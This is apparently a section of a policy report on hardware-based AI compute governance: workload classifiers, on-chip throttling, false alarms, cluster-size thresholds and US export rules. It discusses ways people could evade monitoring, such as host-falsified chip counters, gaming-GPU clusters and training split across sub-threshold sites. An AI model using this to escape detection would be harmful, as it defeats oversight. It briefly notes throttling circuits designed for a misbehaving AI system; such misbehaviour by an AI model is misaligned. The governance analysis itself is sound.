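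The telemetry classifier also worked on hardware missing from its training data, as long as that data covered a wide range of chips. When Rahman and Tajdari left out one GPU model, accuracy on that model was still above 99%. When the classifier was trained on a single gaming GPU, its accuracy on data-centre GPUs often fell below 50%. Neither study included AMD GPUs, TPUs or other AI-only chips.

### What training looks like

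Each training step has three phases. In the forward pass, the network processes its inputs, as it does in inference. In the backward pass, the program works out how each weight contributed to the error. In the optimizer update, the program changes the weights. Because the backward pass takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass, training uses roughly three times as much energy per token as processing the same text in inference.

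Suppose an H200 trains a model with 4 billion weights on 4,096 tokens per step. The forward and backward passes take about 10¹⁴ operations, or 0.2 seconds at half the chip's peak FP16 matrix rate. The update takes only a few operations per weight, but it reads and writes about 28 bytes for each one, or 112 GB in all, which takes about 23 milliseconds. The matrix units are idle during that time, so the chip's power use dips four or five times a second.

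Gargiulo and Kulp found that this update is the most distinctive feature of training. Nearly all of the useful signal was below 20,000 Hz, and the phases differed most clearly below 200 Hz.

Once-a-second readings are too slow to show such short dips. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier relies on slower patterns, including total energy used and how power and memory use rise and fall together. They also checked whether arithmetic intensity alone would be enough, but 101 of 286 non-training configurations on an H100 had intensities in the same range as training. Processing a long prompt, for example, involves the same kind of large matrix products as a forward pass.

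Power use in some simulations may dip as regularly as it does in training. For example, a program using emulated FP64 could multiply large matrices for a fraction of a second and then update a grid, a step that depends on memory bandwidth. Neither study measured such a program.

### The non-AI programs in the tests

Gargiulo and Kulp's non-AI set includes four kinds of matrix multiplication, in formats such as FP16, BF16 and 8-bit integers. These are a useful test of the classifier because they would normally keep the matrix units very busy. The classifier made about 30 errors on 930 recordings, but only 40 of the 930 were of matrix multiplication, so its overall accuracy is weak evidence of how well it handled them.

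Most of the non-AI programs are also single operations that the GPU repeats in a loop, such as sorting, a Fourier transform or a sparse matrix product. None is a complete simulation or a game, and none emulates FP64. The 8-bit matrix product comes closest to emulation, but a program that emulates FP64 also has to convert numbers and reassemble the results on the vector units. A language model switches between matrix and vector work similarly, so emulation may be harder to tell from AI than a simple loop of multiplications is.

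The inference recordings are also incomplete, because they cover prompt processing but not token generation, which makes up much of a chatbot's work.

Rahman and Tajdari used more realistic non-AI programs, including particle simulations and the rendering software Blender, but such programs mostly use vector units. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier separates AI from other work largely by memory use, sustained activity and power, and a large simulation on emulated FP64 would probably score high on all three. They list no games, so neural rendering is also untested.

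There is therefore good evidence that language-model training can be distinguished from ordinary GPU work, but little evidence that it can be distinguished from the programs a restriction would be most likely to affect by mistake.

### Programs that belong to two categories

Better measurements would not settle every case. A neural weather model, for example, predicts the next state of the atmosphere with a neural network instead of solving the equations of air flow. Google DeepMind trained one, GraphCast, on about 40 years of weather records in roughly four weeks, using 32 TPUs. The trained model can produce a ten-day forecast in under a minute on a single TPU.

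Training GraphCast, a weather forecasting model, involves a forward pass, a backward pass and an optimizer update, so a classifier should correctly label it as AI training. Physical measurements can show how a program computes but not what the result is for, so a restriction based on that label would also stop a weather centre from building a better forecast. A limit on the amount of computing would handle this case better, since GraphCast took far less computing to train than a leading language model.

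A simulation that calls a neural network is harder to label. Some climate models replace a slow part of the physics, such as cloud formation, with a small network called a surrogate. Suppose each time step takes 10 milliseconds, with 7 for stencils and 3 for the surrogate. A reading once a second would combine about 100 steps, so the government would have to decide how much neural-network computation makes a program count as AI.

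If the limit were half the running time, this climate model would be exempt. But if its developers replaced more of the physics, so that the surrogate took 6 of every 10 milliseconds, the chip would restrict it. Slowing only the neural part wouldn't help much, because with the surrogate at a tenth of its normal speed, the original time step would take 37 milliseconds and the whole simulation would run almost four times slower.

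Games have begun to include language models too. The life simulation *inZOI*, released in 2025, can run one with half a billion weights on the player's graphics card to plan what its characters do. A future game might use a model with 4 billion weights in NVFP4 and generate 20 tokens per second. An RTX 5090 running it would read 45 GB of weights per second, which is 2.5% of the card's memory bandwidth.

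A limiter that reacted to every language model would needlessly slow this game. Ignoring small loads would avoid that, and the limiter could still detect a card that spends all its bandwidth generating text. The government would have to raise the limit as games adopted larger models. It would also have to exempt some training, because a few rendering techniques train a tiny network during play.

### Building the restriction into a chip

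To act on a classification, a chip would need trustworthy sensors, a protected circuit that runs the classifier or receives signed orders, and a way to slow the work. Ma, Forzani and colleagues (2026) designed circuits that slow the work in *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*. They intended them for an AI system that misbehaves, but a government could also use them to enforce a restriction.

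They simulated an A100 with four controls on its memory system, which includes a cache shared by all the multiprocessors and a small memory inside each one. The table shows how much a language model's main matrix multiplications slowed at the strongest setting.

| Control | Prompt processing | Token generation |
|---|---|---|
| Shared cache cut to an eighth of its size | 80% | 3% |
| Shared cache eight times slower to respond | 3% | 80% |
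| Shared cache limited to an eighth as many replies | 66% | 19% |
| Multiprocessor memory limited to an eighth as many accesses | 63% | 17% |

A chip with a small cache has to keep going back to HBM for the data that prompt processing reuses. Delays have little effect on prompt processing because the chip has plenty of other arithmetic to do in the meantime, but during token generation it has to wait.

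Ma and colleagues also ran six other programs, from scientific computing, graphics and format conversion. The three controls on the shared cache slowed these much less than they slowed the language model. So did the control on multiprocessor memory, except in the case of a stencil simulation. But switching off some of the chip's cores slowed nearly everything.

These results are promising, but the six programs were small samples supplied by Nvidia. The controls work by limiting the supply of data to large matrix multiplications, which a quantum chemistry program also performs. Emulated FP64 would probably slow down about as much as prompt processing does.

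Each control needs at most about 10,000 one-bit storage circuits, a small addition to a chip with 54 billion transistors, and takes full effect in less than a tenth of a millisecond. Recognising the workload is harder, and Ma and colleagues leave that to others. Rahman and Tajdari suggest combining a classifier like their own with such hardware limits.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, April 2026) rated the readiness of 20 ways to monitor or control AI chips. It predates the two classifier studies. Four of its ratings matter most here.

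| Mechanism | Readiness |
|---|---|
| Workload classification | Usable now if the operator cooperates; near-term if the operator may not |
| Counting operations on the chip | Needs research and development |
| Off-switches inside the chip | Needs research and development |
| Slowing or disabling chips remotely | Needs research and development; politically speculative |

Ansari cites an estimate that on-chip counting would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to become widespread. If chip makers started at the end of 2026, it would become widespread between 2032 and 2034.

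One proposal in the same survey would slow a GPU to 1% of its speed when its licence expired. An H100 would then have about 0.7 TFLOPS of FP64, so the slowdown would stop simulation as well as AI. A workload restriction would have to be much more selective.

Current chips also can't guarantee that their readings are genuine. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) points out that even the H100 has no sealed record of its activity, and that whoever controls the host computer can falsify the chip's counters. This is less of a problem in a cloud data centre, where the provider controls the host computer, but it is a serious problem for exported chips, because the buyer controls both the chip and the host computer. An external probe wouldn't rely on the chip's counters, but Gargiulo and Kulp say it would need physical access and probably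 continuous on-site monitoring.

### The cost of false alarms

The effect of a 3.06% false-alarm rate depends on how common the restricted work is. Training made up 62% of the runs in Rahman and Tajdari's dataset, but it might be very rare among GPUs that a laboratory bought for simulation. The table applies their error rates to 100,000 GPUs, each checked once.

| GPUs training a model | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are false |
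|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 9,890 | 2,754 | 22% |
| 1,000 | 989 | 3,029 | 75% |
| 100 | 99 | 3,057 | 97% |

If one GPU in a hundred is training a model, three out of four alarms are false. The false-alarm rate for simulations could be higher or lower than 3.06%, which is an average over all non-training work, including inference.

Repeating the check would remove some errors. A classifier that checks a GPU every 30 seconds makes 2,880 decisions a day, and at this error rate about 88 of them would be false alarms. The regulator could ignore isolated alarms and act only when most of the decisions over several hours agreed. But a simulation whose normal pattern resembles training would still be flagged, because the classifier would make the same mistake all day.

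Automatic slowdowns would be especially harmful on supercomputers. In many simulations, all the GPUs have to finish one time step before any can start the next, so a single slow GPU delays the rest. With a false-alarm rate of 3.06%, about 31 of 1,000 GPUs would wrongly slow down at each check. Even if the rate were one in 10,000, each check of the 1,000 GPUs would have roughly a 10% chance of slowing the whole simulation, assuming the errors were independent.

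A regulator can reduce false alarms by requiring stronger evidence before the classifier raises one, but the classifier will then miss more training. It seems much safer to have people investigate alarms than to let the chip act on them automatically.

### Privacy and monitored sales

Built-in readings are fairly good for privacy, because they contain no weights, training data or program code. But they do show when a GPU is busy and roughly what it is doing, which a company or weapons laboratory might want to keep secret. Cloud customers already accept some monitoring. According to Ansari, providers routinely collect data on chip hours, power and network use for billing and other purposes. Constant reports from home gaming PCs would be far more intrusive and have little benefit, since a single card can train only small models.

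Faster measurements can expose more information. Gargiulo and Kulp cite earlier work that used physical signals to recover the design and weights of neural networks, and even users' text. Their own classifier was still about 95% accurate with 38,000 samples a second, 1/256 of the original rate, so a regulator could collect much less data than they did.

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests that ways of checking how chips are used could reduce the need for broad export controls. A government could approve the sale of a chip like the MI430X to a weather centre if the centre agreed to let inspectors monitor its workloads. The centre would declare its neural weather models in advance, and inspectors would follow up any other training they detected. At the measured error rate, a check of 1,000 GPUs would produce about 30 false alarms. Many of these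 would probably come from the same few programs, and the centre could explain each program once.

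## Restricting by quantity rather than by type

A government could regulate only large concentrations of chips, whatever their type, instead of monitoring what the chips do. This would protect gamers very well but scientists less well, because supercomputing centres also run thousands of accelerators.

### The case for exempting small amounts

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) recommends that rules on AI computing exclude small-scale AI and non-AI computing. It estimates that data-centre AI chips made up less than 1% of the advanced chips produced in 2022 (those from 7-nanometre processes or newer) and about one in 400,000 of all chips. A rule aimed at data-centre AI chips would therefore leave nearly all computers unaffected.

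Leading AI models also cost far more than any individual or university laboratory could pay. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train. Sastry and colleagues calculate that renting enough H100s for this would cost about $100 million if the chips ran at 30% of their peak rate. A 2023 US executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Training a model at that threshold would cost about $500 million at the same prices.

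But Sastry and colleagues warn that consumer hardware and AI hardware may become harder to separate. In principle, someone could link many gaming GPUs to train a large model.

### Gaming cards in bulk

Aarne and Petrie consider an international agreement under which AI chips would carry a tamper-resistant processor that proves what the chip is doing. They think it could probably exempt gaming GPUs, even though they rate the best ones highly for AI. They base this on the legal and practical barriers to using gaming GPUs in bulk, the number that exist, and how visible a mass purchase would be.

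Nvidia's driver licence would not stop a hostile government from using gaming GPUs in data centres. *Are Consumer GPUs a Problem for US Export Controls?*, a study of Chinese access to these cards by the think tank IAPS, finds that the practical problems are probably manageable with a lot of engineering. IAPS estimates that data-centre GPUs were about three times as fast as gaming GPUs for training large models in 2025, and expects the gap to reach five times by 2035.

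The supply of gaming GPUs also seems larger than Aarne and Petrie suggest. IAPS estimates that a well-funded Chinese effort could collect hundreds of thousands or even millions of them over ten years, though better enforcement could cut the number to about a third. The cards would be enough to replicate GPT-4 quickly but not to keep up with the best models. They would also add relatively little computing power, at most about a fifth as much as China's own production of AI chips.

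A much better argument is that a large cluster of gaming cards is easier to detect. Matching the dense FP16 matrix rate of 10,000 H100s would take about 47,000 RTX 5090s. At launch prices the gaming cards would cost $94 million, compared with roughly $300 million for the H100s, but they would draw 27 megawatts instead of 7. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that satellites reliably detect data centres above about 10 megawatts. A site below that level could power at most about 17,000 RTX 5090s, matching the FP16 matrix rate of 3,700 H100s. The power needed for cooling and CPUs would reduce the number further.

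Aarne and Petrie add that inspectors could ask distributors to prove that a random sample of cards went to ordinary customers. Small stockpiles would still escape notice, but their owners could do little more than run and adapt existing models.

### Training over slow links

Someone who wanted to avoid a large, visible site could spread the cards over many small ones. Training methods designed for slow connections let each site train its own copy of the model for hundreds of steps before the sites average their changes, instead of combining changes after every step.

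Suppose several sites train a model with 10 billion weights and compress each weight's change to one byte. Each site has to send about 10 GB, which takes 800 seconds at 100 megabits per second. If a training step takes 10 seconds, exchanging changes after every step would leave the GPUs idle 99% of the time, compared with 14% if the sites exchanged them every 500 steps.

Developers have used such methods to train real models. In November 2024 the start-up Prime Intellect finished INTELLECT-1, which has 10 billion weights, using data-centre GPUs on three continents. A group of developers trained Covenant-72B, which has 72 billion weights, over the internet on about 1.1 trillion tokens and described it in March 2026. Its training took roughly 5 × 10²³ operations, eight times as many as INTELLECT-1 but only a fortieth as many as GPT-4.

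Gaming cards in people's homes are much harder to use, because an RTX 5090 has enough memory to train at most 2 billion weights. A 10-billion-weight model would have to be split across at least five cards, which would pass intermediate results to one another throughout each step. For a batch of 8,192 tokens, each represented by 4,096 sixteen-bit numbers, one transfer would take 5.4 seconds at 100 megabits per second, while the arithmetic on each card would take about 0.3 seconds. Better compression would shorten the transfers, but Aarne and Petrie seem right that home computers are unlikely ever to train a leading model.

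Scher and Thiergart (2024) point out that cryptocurrency miners have already pooled their hardware, but mining is a poor precedent because each card can search for solutions almost independently.

Spreading AI chips over several data centres is a more serious problem. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 100,000 H100s split among 20 sites. Each site would have 5,000 chips and draw about 6 megawatts, too little for satellites to detect reliably. Even if this made training 30% more expensive, a government could afford it.

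AI companies already link data centres openly. Shilov (2026), in *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters*, reports that the largest clusters are outgrowing single sites and that Google, Cisco and Marvell are working on networks to connect them across regions. Because these networks are purpose-built, they are weak evidence about whether AI systems can be trained over ordinary internet connections. But a rule that counted chips separately in each building would miss some of the largest AI systems.

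Scher and Thiergart also suggest limiting the links between chips. Inspectors could allow groups of 128 chips with fast internal connections but only a very slow connection to anything outside. That could be enough to run a model and send its text to users, but not to train one. It would also be too slow for large simulations, which, like training, exchange data between chips at every time step.

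### Supercomputers and AI clusters

A limit on quantity easily separates a gamer's single card from an AI cluster, but supercomputers are much closer to the limit. JUPITER, a public research machine in Jülich, Germany, has about 24,000 Nvidia GH200s, each with a GPU as fast as an H100. El Capitan, which the US government uses mainly for nuclear weapons research, has 44,544 AMD MI300As. The table compares them with Colossus, the cluster that Elon Musk's company xAI built in 2024, and with a hypothetical cluster of 100,000 B300s.

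| System | Accelerators | TPP of each | Total TPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| JUPITER | About 24,000 | 15,824 | 0.38 billion |
| El Capitan | 44,544 | About 15,700 | 0.70 billion |
| Colossus in 2024 | 100,000 | 15,824 | 1.6 billion |
| Cluster of B300s | 100,000 | 60,000 | 6 billion |

The B300 cluster has about four times as many chips as JUPITER but 16 times the TPP. The largest AI companies have even more. Morales (2026), in *Elon Musk's SpaceXAI to add another 660,000 AI GPUs this year*, reports that SpaceXAI is approaching a total of 1.44 million GPUs. If the 660,000 new GPUs were all B300s, they alone would have about 40 billion TPP, as much as 100 JUPITERs, though they may not all be in one cluster.

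A threshold of 1 billion TPP, equivalent to about 63,000 H100s or 16,700 B300s, would cover both AI clusters but neither supercomputer. The revoked executive order's limit for clusters was somewhat higher, at 10²⁰ operations per second in one data centre, or 1.6 billion TPP in FP16.

Limits on quantity would still allow a lot of large-scale AI training. At 30% of its peak FP16 rate, JUPITER could train a model of GPT-4's size in about a month. A cluster of H100s just below the threshold could complete 10²⁶ operations in two months.

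The threshold would also soon start to cover scientific machines. Germany's Blue Lion and the US machine Doudna will both use Rubin GPUs, and only about 7,100 of those are needed to reach 1 billion TPP. If JUPITER's owners replaced its chips with the same number of Rubins, its TPP would rise to 3.4 billion. Raising the threshold to 4 billion would exempt that machine, but also a cluster of 66,000 B300s.

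Laboratories could partly avoid this problem by choosing chips built for simulation. A machine that reached exascale in native FP64 would have a total TPP of about 0.2 billion with AMD's MI430Xs, but at least 4.2 billion with Rubins. Quantity limits therefore work better if manufacturers keep making separate chips for science.

### The November 2026 rule

The United States now has a rule that depends on both the amount of computing and the type of user. Since 19 November 2026, exporters have needed a licence if they know that advanced AI chips will go into a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China or certain other countries. That threshold is about 760 H100s, 200 B300s or 86 Rubins.

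Until then, Chinese companies could legally rent chips abroad that they could not import. US officials had held since 2009 that renting out computing power was not an export (*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, 2026). *China's ByteDance gained access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips* (Morales, 2026) describes one such arrangement at a data centre in Norway. Together, those chips have about 80 million TPP, more than six times the new threshold.

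According to Morrison Foerster, the rule covers companies that divide their chips between sites by adding together linked data centres, meaning those that share resources and balance work as a single system. It also covers chips that a data centre bought for someone else but starts using for Chinese customers. Data centres that already exceeded the threshold have 90 days to obtain a licence. A customer might still rent fewer chips from each of several unconnected providers, but training one model across them would require methods that work over slow connections, and connecting the sites might bring them under the rule.

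Identifying the user solves part of the supercomputer problem. JUPITER has 32 times the threshold of 12 million TPP, but this control would affect it only if it supplied more than that amount to companies from the listed countries. However, the control applies regardless of what those companies do with the chips, so a Chinese carmaker that rented 800 H100s to simulate crashes would face the same requirement as an AI developer.

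The rule also still depends on chip type, because only advanced AI chips count towards the threshold. This matters for machines such as China's LineShine, which uses only CPUs. *AMD And Nvidia Are Neck And Neck In HPC Supercomputing* (Morgan, 2026) describes it as the world's fastest supercomputer. Its peak FP64 rate is 2.74 million TFLOPS, which multiplied by 64 bits gives 175 million TPP. That is about 15 times a limit of 12 million TPP, so LineShine would be covered if the limit applied to processors of every kind.

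Another part of the rule has no such threshold and requires licences for advanced AI chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for qualifying buyers headquartered in the US. A week after the rule took effect, *Nvidia stops AI GPU shipments to Southeast Asia* (Morales, 2026) reported that Dell, Supermicro and other server makers had been told to suspend deliveries to the four Southeast Asian countries. If the report is right, the halt could also delay equipment for universities and scientific centres there.

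An exemption for small orders would reduce that overreach. The US government included one in its January 2025 rule, which imposed licence requirements worldwide, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025). Most buyers could have received up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, without a licence. The government never enforced the rule and formally withdrew most of it in November 2026.

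### Licensing known centres

A government could also license large scientific centres by name, instead of looking for a threshold that exempts them all. There are few, and most publish their location, owner and hardware. The United States already has a similar system for some data centres abroad. Once officials approve a centre, it can receive chips without a separate licence for each shipment.

The licence could limit each AI project instead of the whole machine, and leave simulations unlimited. At 30% of its peak FP16 rate, JUPITER performs about 2.2 × 10²⁶ operations a year. If no AI project could use more than 5% of that, the largest could train a model with about half the computation used to train GPT-4. Public centres already award computing time to individual projects and record how much each uses, so they could enforce this fairly easily, monitoring the workloads of users they did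 not trust.

Licensing gives officials a lot of discretion, though. They could favour established centres or friendly countries, and a new laboratory might wait months for approval. Officials also could not assume that a public centre does only science, because JUPITER and other European supercomputers offer time to AI developers.

Secret government machines are harder to license under an international agreement. The United States could exempt El Capitan from its own law, but China would have to trust that nobody was using the machine to train a prohibited model. Foreign inspectors could check, but few governments would let them into a weapons laboratory.

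Licensing also does nothing about centres that governments have not found. Koopmanschap and Barten cite work by Epoch AI that looked only for large sites and located just 15% of the world's 20.2 million AI chips. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the chips to specific companies. Many of the other 4.5 million probably belong to smaller, legitimate companies, but 1% of those chips would be enough for almost two machines the size of JUPITER.
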